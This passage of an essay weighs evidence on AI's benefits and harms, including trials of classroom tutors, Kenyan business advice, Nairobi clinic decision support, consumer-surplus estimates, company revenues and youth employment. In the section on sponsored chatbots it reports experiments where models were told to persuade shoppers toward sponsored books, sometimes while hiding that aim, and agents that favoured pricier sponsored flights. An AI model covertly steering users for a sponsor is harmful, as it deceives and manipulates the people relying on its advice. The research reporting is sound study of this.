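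Drago doubts that those programmes would survive once governments no longer needed their people. He also quotes a caveat from Barnett's own essay, that AGI "may well be negative for human welfare" if people lost their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution. So even Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, makes the benefit depend on governance, because someone has to protect people's property. If full automation is inevitable, governance becomes more urgent, because societies can't avoid the problem by refusing the technology.

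### The deaths after Germany closed its reactors

Accelerationists have a stronger case when they argue that societies can stop a technology and regret it. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany decided to close all 17 of its nuclear reactors. Eight shut that year, two more had closed by the end of 2017, and the last three shut in 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine-learning program on hourly data about power plants, electricity demand, weather and fuel prices from 2010 to 2017, then used it to predict each plant's output with and without the closures. With the closures, nuclear plants produced 53 terawatt-hours less a year. Plants burning hard coal replaced more than half of that electricity, and imports and gas plants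 replaced most of the rest.

The extra coal and gas raised carbon dioxide emissions from German power plants by 13 percent. Jarvis and colleagues combined each plant's emissions with earlier research on air pollution and health, and calculated that the closures caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year, or about 7,500 between March 2011 and the end of 2017. For comparison, a group of UN agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that the Chernobyl accident might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, though other estimates are higher.

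The researchers put the total cost of the closures at $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from the deaths, and found that the savings from fewer accidents and less waste were far smaller. The number of deaths is uncertain, and their cost fell by about half when the researchers instead used readings from pollution monitors near the plants and counted only people living within 20 kilometres. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) reports that the published version of the study, which runs to 2019, puts the health costs at 3 to 8 billion euros a year. Even after allowing for the possibility that the closures had sped up investment in renewables, the researchers found that coal and imports replaced most of the nuclear power.

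In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests people remember a nuclear accident but can't trace a particular death from lung or heart disease to a particular power station. Voters and governments may make the same mistake with AI. If a medical AI system harms a patient, the case will be in the news, but nobody will know which patients a banned system would have saved.

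The energy researcher Mark Delucchi told Grist that experts already knew coal did more harm than nuclear power, and that the more important question is how much nuclear power the world should have in the long term. He is right, but Germany also chose which plants to close first. It could have kept its reactors and used its new wind and solar power to close coal plants instead. The deaths from coal are therefore a strong argument against restricting a technology without asking what people will use in its place. They don't show that restriction is futile, since Germany did give up nuclear power.

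### Institutions and the speed of change

Even when nobody restricts a technology, people may take a long time to benefit from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) adopt the "normal technology" group's view that institutions set the pace of AI's effects. They also expect AI itself to keep improving quickly and to transform society. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, because those technologies changed nearly everything but remained tools that people controlled.

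Kapoor and colleagues think that slowing AI down can gain valuable time, but that protecting the status quo for its own sake does harm. Their example is opposition to self-driving cars, even though the cars are safer than human drivers. They reject two common attitudes. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same, so these critics concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

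In medicine, they accept that AI may find new drugs quickly and that clinical trials will still take years, so they ask how to speed up the trials, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. Faster trials made a large difference with the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December, whereas vaccines had usually taken around ten years. Scientists had spent years preparing the method, but the trials also went faster because governments paid in advance and companies ran stages of the work at the same time.

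Their argument is strongest where people can benefit only through hospitals, courts or schools. As with Fukuyama's water systems, doing harm takes far less cooperation than doing good, so slow institutions may hold back AI's benefits more than its dangers. Partly for this reason, Kapoor and colleagues want much more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, which they call the most neglected defence.

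The competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI might also weaken the obstacles they describe. How soon that happens depends partly on whether AI can do work with no clear right answer. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and its performance on tasks a computer can check. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

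If slow clinical trials are delaying cures, accelerationists who want to prevent deaths from disease could push for faster trials. That would bring cures to patients sooner, whether people or machines discovered them, without anyone having to build a more dangerous AI system.

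## Experiments in which the same AI helped or harmed

Researchers can test AI systems much as they test drugs, by randomly assigning who gets a chatbot, or which version of it, so that later differences between the groups are probably due to the chatbot. The most useful experiments for judging what governance can change give both groups the same underlying model, so any difference probably comes from how someone set it up or who used it. Most of these studies last between an hour and a few months, so they measure the effect of one decision about how to use AI and can't show what AI does to wages or politics. All of them used models weaker than the best of late 2026.

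### A maths class in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils. After the teacher went over a topic, each class practised in one of three ways, which the researchers assigned at random. Some pupils had only their notes and textbook, others had a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest had a tutoring version of the same model that gave hints instead of answers. According to The Hechinger Report, the researchers did this for four topics in autumn 2023, each time with 90 minutes of practice followed by a test without AI.

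During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot did 48 percent better than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor did 127 percent better. On the test, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the group without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI. The researchers read pupils' messages and found that many had asked the plain chatbot for the answer.

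The two versions differed in accuracy as well as teaching style. The plain chatbot solved only half the problems correctly, while the researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions in advance. Some of the harm may therefore have come from wrong explanations, which a stronger model would avoid. But a chatbot that is always right is also better to copy from, so a stronger model might not help a pupil who wants to finish quickly.

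Pupils misjudged how much they had learned. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think it had made them learn less, and those with the tutor thought they had done much better on the test than they had. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that even high achievers were too optimistic.

### Later trials in schools

A World Bank trial in Nigeria had a better result with a publicly available chatbot. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues invited first-year pupils at nine public secondary schools in Benin City to an after-school English programme and chose participants at random from those who were interested. In twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, the participants used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided them through tasks that matched the curriculum. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* reports that English scores rose by 0.23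 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile.

The chatbot may not have caused all of the improvement, because these pupils also got 18 extra hours of English with a teacher, which would probably have helped even without the chatbot. Still, a general-purpose chatbot evidently doesn't have to harm learning if a teacher decides how pupils use it.

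Some people also learn well with an ordinary chatbot and no teacher. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and they were still ahead a week later. They also broke the rules more often on the first test, which could account for up to a third of their gain on it.

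The effect seems to have depended on what students asked the AI to do. Those who asked for explanations kept their higher test scores and tended to write better essays a week later. Those who had it write for them produced better essays on the day, but the improvement disappeared once they had to write alone. This comparison is weaker than the main one because students chose how to use the AI, and the more motivated ones may have asked for explanations. It does fit the randomised experiments reviewed by Contractor and Reyes, who found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, with losses mostly where AI could do the practice for the learner and gains mostly where it acted as a coach.

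*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, reports an experiment on tutor design with 770 high-school pupils in Taipei who took a five-month programming course in 2025. All of them had the same chatbot, which held back answers until they had made a real effort. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem, using their earlier attempts and chatbot conversations to estimate what they knew. This second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. Because both groups had the same chatbot, its ability can't explain the difference.

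But good design doesn't guarantee a large benefit. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tutor on more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee. The tutor avoided giving direct answers. The comparison group used the same maths website, with its videos and worked solutions, but no AI. This is a harder test than comparing AI with nothing, and closer to the choice many schools face. The AI helped pupils recover from mistakes in fewer attempts but slowed them down. A week later, the clearest gain was about three percentage points on one kind of question, among pupils who'd had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. The statistical evidence for even that gain was weak.

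### Business advice in Kenya

The same AI with the same design can still help some people and harm others. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. Half could message a business adviser based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. The researchers detected no average effect on revenue and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment gained just over 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse.

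The two kinds of owner asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the difference to the owner's judgment. Cutting prices, for example, might bring customers to a shop with healthy margins but ruin one that barely covers its costs.

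If a strong business earned 400 a month and a weak one 100, these effects would raise the first to 460 and lower the second to 92. Their combined income would rise from 500 to 552, but the poorer owner would be worse off. Both groups had access to the adviser, and nobody designed it to favour the strong. Wide access to AI, which Andreessen and many of his critics want, may not be enough to spread the benefits if people need good judgment to use it.

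The result needs replication, since estimates for subgroups are less reliable than the average for the whole sample. The experiment also couldn't show what would happen if every business in Kenya had the adviser. A shop that gains 15 percent may be taking customers from neighbours outside the study, in which case the country as a whole gains less.

### A second opinion in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor, see most of Penda's patients. The tool checks their notes as they type and shows a green tick, a yellow warning they can open, or a red warning they have to acknowledge, but the officers make every decision.

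*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinical officers who had an AI tool with visits to officers who didn't, 39,849 visits in all. Independent physicians read a sample of the records without knowing which visits had involved AI. They found 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment where officers had the tool. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff took part. The physicians judged only what officers had written down, so the tool could have improved the ratings by prompting fuller notes, without improving the care.

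A later trial measured what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients of 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, again improved the notes and the treatment plans in them, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had it and 2.0 percent of the others. After the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimate slightly favoured the AI, but the difference could easily have been chance.

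The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Treatment failed for only about 20 patients in 1,000 to begin with, so that range includes both a large proportional improvement and none. They think Penda's standards were already high, which left less to improve, and that some benefits might take longer than 14 days to appear. The tool can also change a child's life in a case too rare to affect the average. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri believes she would have missed an infant's heart defect without it.

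Poor advice doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. When experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial, they considered 92 percent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases and ignored it in 23 percent. The experts thought 72 percent of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

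In the earlier study, officers had also left many red warnings unresolved in the first month. Penda then arranged for respected colleagues to coach them and showed every officer how they compared with their peers. Officers began to act on more of the warnings, and the tool's effect on errors grew. The later trial added no such measures, because it was meant to test the tool under ordinary conditions. Persuading officers to act on the advice they already had would probably have made more difference to these patients than a more accurate model.

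### Chatbots that work for a sponsor

In the schools and clinics, the people who set up the AI wanted pupils to learn and patients to recover. A company that sells recommendations may have a different aim from its customers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) tested this on 2,012 American e-book readers, who each picked a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time.

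One group used a search engine that listed sponsored books first. The other four groups used chatbots based on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table's last column shows how well participants identified the promoted books, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
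| Search engine with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book. Telling the same models to persuade shoppers raised that share by 34 percentage points, and the effect was similar for all five models.

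Only 22 percent of people who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias, and only 15 percent did when the researchers had told the chatbot to hide its aim. The warning and labels helped people identify the sponsored books, but the share who chose one fell too little to rule out chance. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people learn from a label that a book is sponsored, but not how the chatbot is steering them. The chatbot often praised the sponsored books, but it was most successful in conversations where it raised doubts about the others or described them flatly.

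It is less clear that the shoppers lost anything. Afterwards they could swap their book for one dollar, and those who had talked to a persuading chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. But the sponsored books were a random selection, so they were probably as good as the rest. A real seller has most reason to promote whatever earns the highest profit, and being steered matters more if the product is a loan or a medicine. ProMarket describes another experiment in which people who took shopping advice from conversational AI spent more without getting better products.

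A smaller study suggests that a more capable chatbot can benefit the advertiser. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (AIhub, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 179 people everyday tasks and a chatbot with no ads, hidden ads or labelled ads. Half of those who saw labelled ads said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. *Ads That Talk Back* (Tang) reports that people who used GPT-4o with ads found it more helpful than the version without ads. They were also less critical of the products it recommended than people who used the older GPT-3.5, one of whom complained that the bot was "more of a salesperson".

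Models also differ in how they treat customers whose interests conflict with a sponsor's. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington had 23 models help book flights. According to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026), 15 of them favoured a more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time.

### Whether use and competition fix bad designs

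Accelerationists can find a good deal of support in these experiments. The plain chatbot harmed Turkish pupils, but the same study included a version that avoided the harm, and two of the researchers then helped build the Taipei system, which improved on standard practice. *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this argument and describes the importance of the tutor's design as in some ways the main lesson of the Turkish study.

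Penda's staff similarly found that closing one red warning could trigger another before the officer had finished typing, and that the tool was too slow when many people used it at once. They fixed both problems within months. Barnett credits this process with making planes and lifts safe. No regulator had to order these fixes or the later improvements to classroom chatbots, and a ban on those chatbots in 2023 might have prevented the improvements.

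But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can fix it. The Turkish pupils didn't know the chatbot was hurting their learning, and the researchers found out only by comparing them with pupils who hadn't used it, on a test taken without AI. A company that competes for pupils' approval could easily lose customers if its chatbot made pupils think harder. Competition works better when the buyer is a school system that measures results, as in Taipei, where the city government helped run the trial.

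Penda also wanted its tool's faults fixed, whereas a company that earns money from hidden persuasion has a reason to keep it. A rival could attract customers by promising neutral advice, and the drop in the number of people who kept their books suggests that some resent being steered once they know about it. But customers have to find out first, and most of the shoppers in the experiment had not realized they were being steered.

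The usual regulation also did poorly, since warnings and labels barely changed what people chose. Salvi and colleagues suggest stronger measures, such as separating recommendations from a company's commercial aims or letting independent auditors inspect the instructions companies give their chatbots. Published comparisons like the flight-booking test could also help competition work by showing customers which models had put the sponsor first.

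## Who has gained so far: users, workers and owners

In his manifesto, Andreessen calls innovation in a market system "philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". He cites the economist William Nordhaus for the claim that a technology's creators capture only about 2 percent of its economic value and everyone else gets the rest. If AI follows this pattern, most of its value will reach the public no matter who owns it.

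### Where the 2 percent comes from

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) studied American non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are what a company earns from innovation beyond the normal return on its investment. Suppose a company finds a way to make a $10 product for $6. If it keeps 7 percent of the $4 saving, it sells the product for $6.28, and its customers gain the other $3.72.

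The 7 percent is Nordhaus's central estimate of the share of the gain that innovators keep in the first year. He compared profits with productivity, since the two should jump together if innovators keep most of the gain. Profits rose only a little when productivity jumped, which put the innovators' initial share between 6 and 10 percent. That share then shrinks as rivals copy the idea, patents expire and better products arrive. He couldn't measure the rate of decline from the same data, so he assumed 20 percent a year, in line with records of how long companies keep renewing their patents. At that rate, an innovator keeps less than 1 percent of the gain after ten years.

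Customers go on benefiting long after the innovator's profits fade. To compare the two streams, Nordhaus assumed that the economy grows by 3 percent a year and that money a year from now is worth 10 percent less than money today. A benefit to society that starts at $1 a year is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or about $14.30. The innovator's part starts at 7 cents and shrinks by 20 percent a year, so it is worth 0.07/(0.10 − 0.03 + 0.20), or about 26 cents. These rounded figures give the innovator 1.8 percent of the total. Nordhaus's own result is 2.2 percent, and his alternative estimates run from 1.3 to 3.3 percent. His 2005 revision, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion.

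Andreessen reports the number correctly, but it is an average of very different inventions over half a century. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the research, points out that nobody can charge for public knowledge such as better weather forecasts, while drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part of what their products are worth. Nordhaus expected innovators in information technology to keep a relatively small share of the value, because information costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy. That supports Andreessen's case, and so does how quickly cheaper models have matched expensive ones. But the leading models run on their owners' computers, where rivals can't simply copy them.

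Nordhaus's definition of profit is a bigger problem. He treats the normal return on capital as a cost, so by his measure someone who owns a thousand data centres and earns an ordinary return on them has captured nothing. Under full automation, ordinary returns on machines could make up nearly all income, as in the models of Restrepo and of Trammell and Patel. Innovators might still capture only 2 percent of the gains from innovation while owners received almost all income. The 98 percent figure also leaves out people who lose from a new technology, as Britain's handloom weavers did.

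### What a chatbot is worth to its users

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure users' gains from AI directly. Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so their spending is a poor measure of what they gain. The researchers instead offered each person money to go a month without ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot or any similar tool, starting the next morning. They picked the sum at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and the person could only accept or refuse. They surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

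From the share of people who refused at each price, the researchers calculated that users in March 2026 would have wanted an average of $124.50 for the month. The median user would have wanted about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million American users and twelve months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion the previous summer.

Valuing every user at the median instead gives a total of only about $16 billion. Economists normally use the average because they want the total loss if everybody had to give the product up, and the median tells you very little about that. Suppose nine people value a chatbot at $10 a month and the tenth, who is blind and uses it to read letters, values it at $1,000. The median of $10 describes a typical user well, but the ten together would lose $1,090 a month without the chatbot.

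The average also depends heavily on a few people. Twelve percent of respondents offered $500 turned it down. The researchers capped each person's value at $500, so these refusals contribute about $60 to the average, nearly half of it. If equal numbers of people saw each amount, about 270 were offered $500 and about 33 refused. Some of them may depend on AI for their living and would really want thousands of dollars, in which case the cap makes the estimate too low. Others may have refused because they lost nothing by refusing.

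Respondents to this survey didn't have to give anything up, and people tend to name higher values when no real money is involved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two reviews of this effect. John List and Craig Gallet found in 2001 that people overstated what goods were worth to them about threefold on average, while James Murphy and colleagues found in 2005 that the typical overstatement was 35 percent. The table applies both corrections to the March 2026 figures, but the corrections are rough because the reviews covered other goods.

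| Way of counting | Value per user per month | US total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| Average, if answers are 35% too high | $92 | $128 billion |
| Average, if answers are three times too high | $41.50 | $57 billion |
| Every user at the median | $11.48 | $16 billion |

My guess is one of the middle rows, though there are also reasons to go higher. The total leaves out users over 64, and respondents may not have thought about the AI inside search engines and customer service. Going without AI for a year might also be more than twelve times as bad as going without it for a month.

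The benefit doesn't seem to go mainly to the well-off. Income was only weakly related to how much people valued the tools, and the researchers found no link with having a college degree. Frequency of use mattered most. Regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than that of people who rarely used AI. This is decent evidence for Andreessen's remark that rich and poor use the same chatbot, though 44 percent of working-age adults weren't using one.

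The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the estimate, put the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the surplus grew mostly because each user valued AI more. Since March, the growth has come from new users, and the value per user has fallen slightly, perhaps because late adopters have less use for the tools.

### What the companies take in

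Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion estimate of consumer surplus with company revenue of $14.2 billion, and conclude that consumers keep most of the value. They describe the $14.2 billion as what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft earned from consumers worldwide in 2025, excluding sales to businesses. But the figure is a forecast by the research firm Gartner (2025) of all end-user spending on generative AI models, which seems to include spending by businesses. It is also for the year before the surplus estimate, and the market has grown enormously since.

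Total revenue in 2026 is much larger. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion between July and September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), more than three and a half times the $4.59 billion that Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives for all of 2025. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that rate, the two companies together would take in about $108 billion a year. In July, Gartner (2026) had forecast that worldwide spending on AI models and platforms would reach $64 billion in 2026.

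Even adding Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue together is questionable. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI came from an attempt to restate its revenue by Anthropic's method. By OpenAI's own method, the figure was $50 billion.

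The companies' share of the value can't be calculated by comparing their $108 billion in revenue with the consumer surplus, because the revenue is worldwide and the surplus is American. Most of Anthropic's business is also with other companies. If a law firm saves more than it pays for Claude, the savings may go to its partners or to clients through lower bills, and a survey of chatbot users would miss both. Nobody has a comparable estimate of what business customers gain.

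OpenAI's revenue allows a somewhat better comparison with consumer surplus. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) reports that the company's third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, about half from consumers and half from businesses, and that it has more than 100 million paying users. At that rate, consumers worldwide pay roughly $20 billion a year. This is about a ninth of the latest surplus estimate for the United States alone, but slightly more than that surplus would be if every user were at the median. I think consumers probably gain more from this exchange than OpenAI does, but how much more depends heavily on the few dozen people who refused $500.

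### How owners have gained without profits

Neither company's revenue covers its costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion, so by Nordhaus's definition the amount they captured was negative. Much of the money they take in goes to suppliers of computing capacity. Financial Express reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure.

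Owners have gained through the value of their shares. Anthropic's stock began trading on November 19, 2026, and The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) put the company's value at $1.3 trillion by the end of the day. The seven co-founders together own about 10 percent, worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). That is nearly as much as a year's estimated surplus for 115 million users, though the shares could lose their value and the surplus recurs every year. Google and Amazon are among the largest shareholders. Small investors could also buy in and received 15 percent of the shares, but demand was so high that about half of the institutions that applied got none.

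Nordhaus offers a way to judge such prices. In his example of the internet boom, if technology companies kept 90 percent of the value they created, their shares should have risen by about $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only 7 percent at first, as innovators usually had, the rise should have been about $410 billion. Share prices had collapsed by the time he published.

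The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. It has about $230 billion in cash, so investors were paying roughly $1.1 trillion for its future profits. If those profits are 2.2 percent of the benefit from its products, the products will eventually have to be worth about $49 trillion in today's money, around two-fifths of what the world produces in a year. An investor could believe this, given what the models can now do. Otherwise, either the price is too high or Anthropic will have to keep a much larger share of the benefit than innovators have in the past. Someone who cites the 2 percent figure to reassure the public shouldn't also expect that larger share.

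### Products that people use and wish away

The consumer-surplus survey has another limit that better answers wouldn't fix, because it asks people what they would lose by giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) found in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this approach can give a badly misleading picture of social media.

In 2023, researchers ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, whose answers could lead to real payments. They first asked how much money each student would want to deactivate their own account for four weeks. They then repeated the question, this time telling students to assume that all the other participants at their university had been asked to deactivate theirs too. Finally, they asked about deactivating all the participants' accounts at once, including the student's own, which the researchers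 promised to do if two-thirds of the university's students signed up.

| What active users would switch off | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own account | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| Their own, with other participants asked to quit | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| Every participant's account | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By the usual measure, TikTok was worth $55 a month to the average user in the study, but the same users would have paid an average of $24 to get rid of it together. The $79 difference is the cost of being the one person left out. About 60 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users preferred the collective shutdown. When asked why they used something they would rather nobody had, they most often mentioned the fear of missing out. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, reports that the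 average payment for shutting down TikTok rises to $43 when students who don't use it are included.

Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have disliked social media more than the rest. But general hostility to technology doesn't explain the result. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, the average student still wanted to keep them, even if everyone else lost theirs too.

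Depending on its use, a chatbot may be like a map, which helps one person without hurting others, or like TikTok, which people may use partly because others do. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 83 percent of users looked for information with AI, and nearly half used it for work. Someone who gets a clear explanation of a tax form doesn't make anybody else's tax form harder. But if all the applicants for a job polish their letters with AI, none of them gains an advantage, and anyone who stopped would look careless. Each would want to be paid to stop alone, yet all of them might be happier if nobody could use AI, though the employer might not be if the letters are better. No amount of data on individual use can distinguish these two cases, so it would be worth offering a campus or a profession the chance to give up chatbots together.

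### Falling prices

In his manifesto, Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices, because every price cut is like a raise for whoever buys the product. By that measure, AI is doing very well. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering questions on a PhD-level science test with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, about 750 times less.

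Owners have evidently lost the value of last year's model, as in Nordhaus's account, but much faster than his 20 percent decay rate, in large part because of competition. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery in 2026 partly to "aggressive price cuts". Total spending has still risen, because people use much more AI and many want the newest models.

But a household doesn't spend much on AI. If it pays $20 a month for a chatbot and $2,000 for rent, a 13-fold fall in the price of the chatbot saves it about $18. Larger savings have to come from other goods that AI makes cheaper to produce. The size of those savings depends on how much of the production cost is for work that AI can do, and on whether sellers compete. Land doesn't get cheaper. Cheaper machines also lower Restrepo's wage ceiling for people who sell the same ability.

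### Young people's jobs

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, the youngest would probably be affected first, because they do the simpler tasks and employers find it easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them. In 2025, using records from the payroll company ADP, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent in relative terms, while more experienced workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. In August 2026, they reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of these young workers was 19 percent below that of their peers.

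In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France similarly reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere since late 2022. It could not detect any fall in total employment.

Canada's statistical agency, by contrast, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to some other cause, such as a weak economy. AI's effect on hiring is hard to isolate in any country because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, just as interest rates were rising sharply and technology companies were starting to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Software jobs,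 which are among the most exposed to AI, would have suffered even without AI.

I find the American evidence more worrying, because the gap has apparently kept growing years after interest rates rose. It is still a gap between groups, and a graduate who doesn't become a programmer may become a nurse. None of the three studies found anything like the fall in the weavers' wages. But firms that stop training beginners will eventually run out of experienced people, and we will need several more years of data to tell whether firms have found a way to do without them.

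### Pay and output

The share of American income that goes to employees is at a record low. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026) puts pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If the share stays below half, 2026 will be the first such year since records began in 1929. One percentage point of American income is roughly $300 billion a year, well above the highest estimate of what chatbot users gain. A small shift of income from workers to owners could therefore cancel out the gains from using chatbots for people who own no stock.

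AI is only one possible cause of the fall in employees' share of income. That share has been drifting down, with interruptions, since around 1970, and economists have also blamed trade, weaker unions and dominant companies. The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026), partly because companies are investing so much in AI. When income grows that fast, workers can earn more than before even if their share falls by a percentage point. Some of the extra profit now going to chipmakers may also disappear when the building boom ends. So far the figures are consistent with the forecast that owners will gain most, but they would look much the same if AI did nothing except attract investment.

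AI doesn't seem to have transformed ordinary work yet, judging by productivity figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, an increase at the low end of the range for the past two years.

Programmers use AI more than almost anyone, so software offers a clue to what is holding back the gains from AI. In a study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

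*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they proposed did double, and the firm later undid no larger a share of them than before, so the extra code wasn't worse. But customers didn't necessarily get twice as much from the firm's products, because somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to try it. Past technologies took years to raise productivity because companies had to reorganise first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect the same of AI, with most of the measured gains arriving late.

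### Whether people think they benefit

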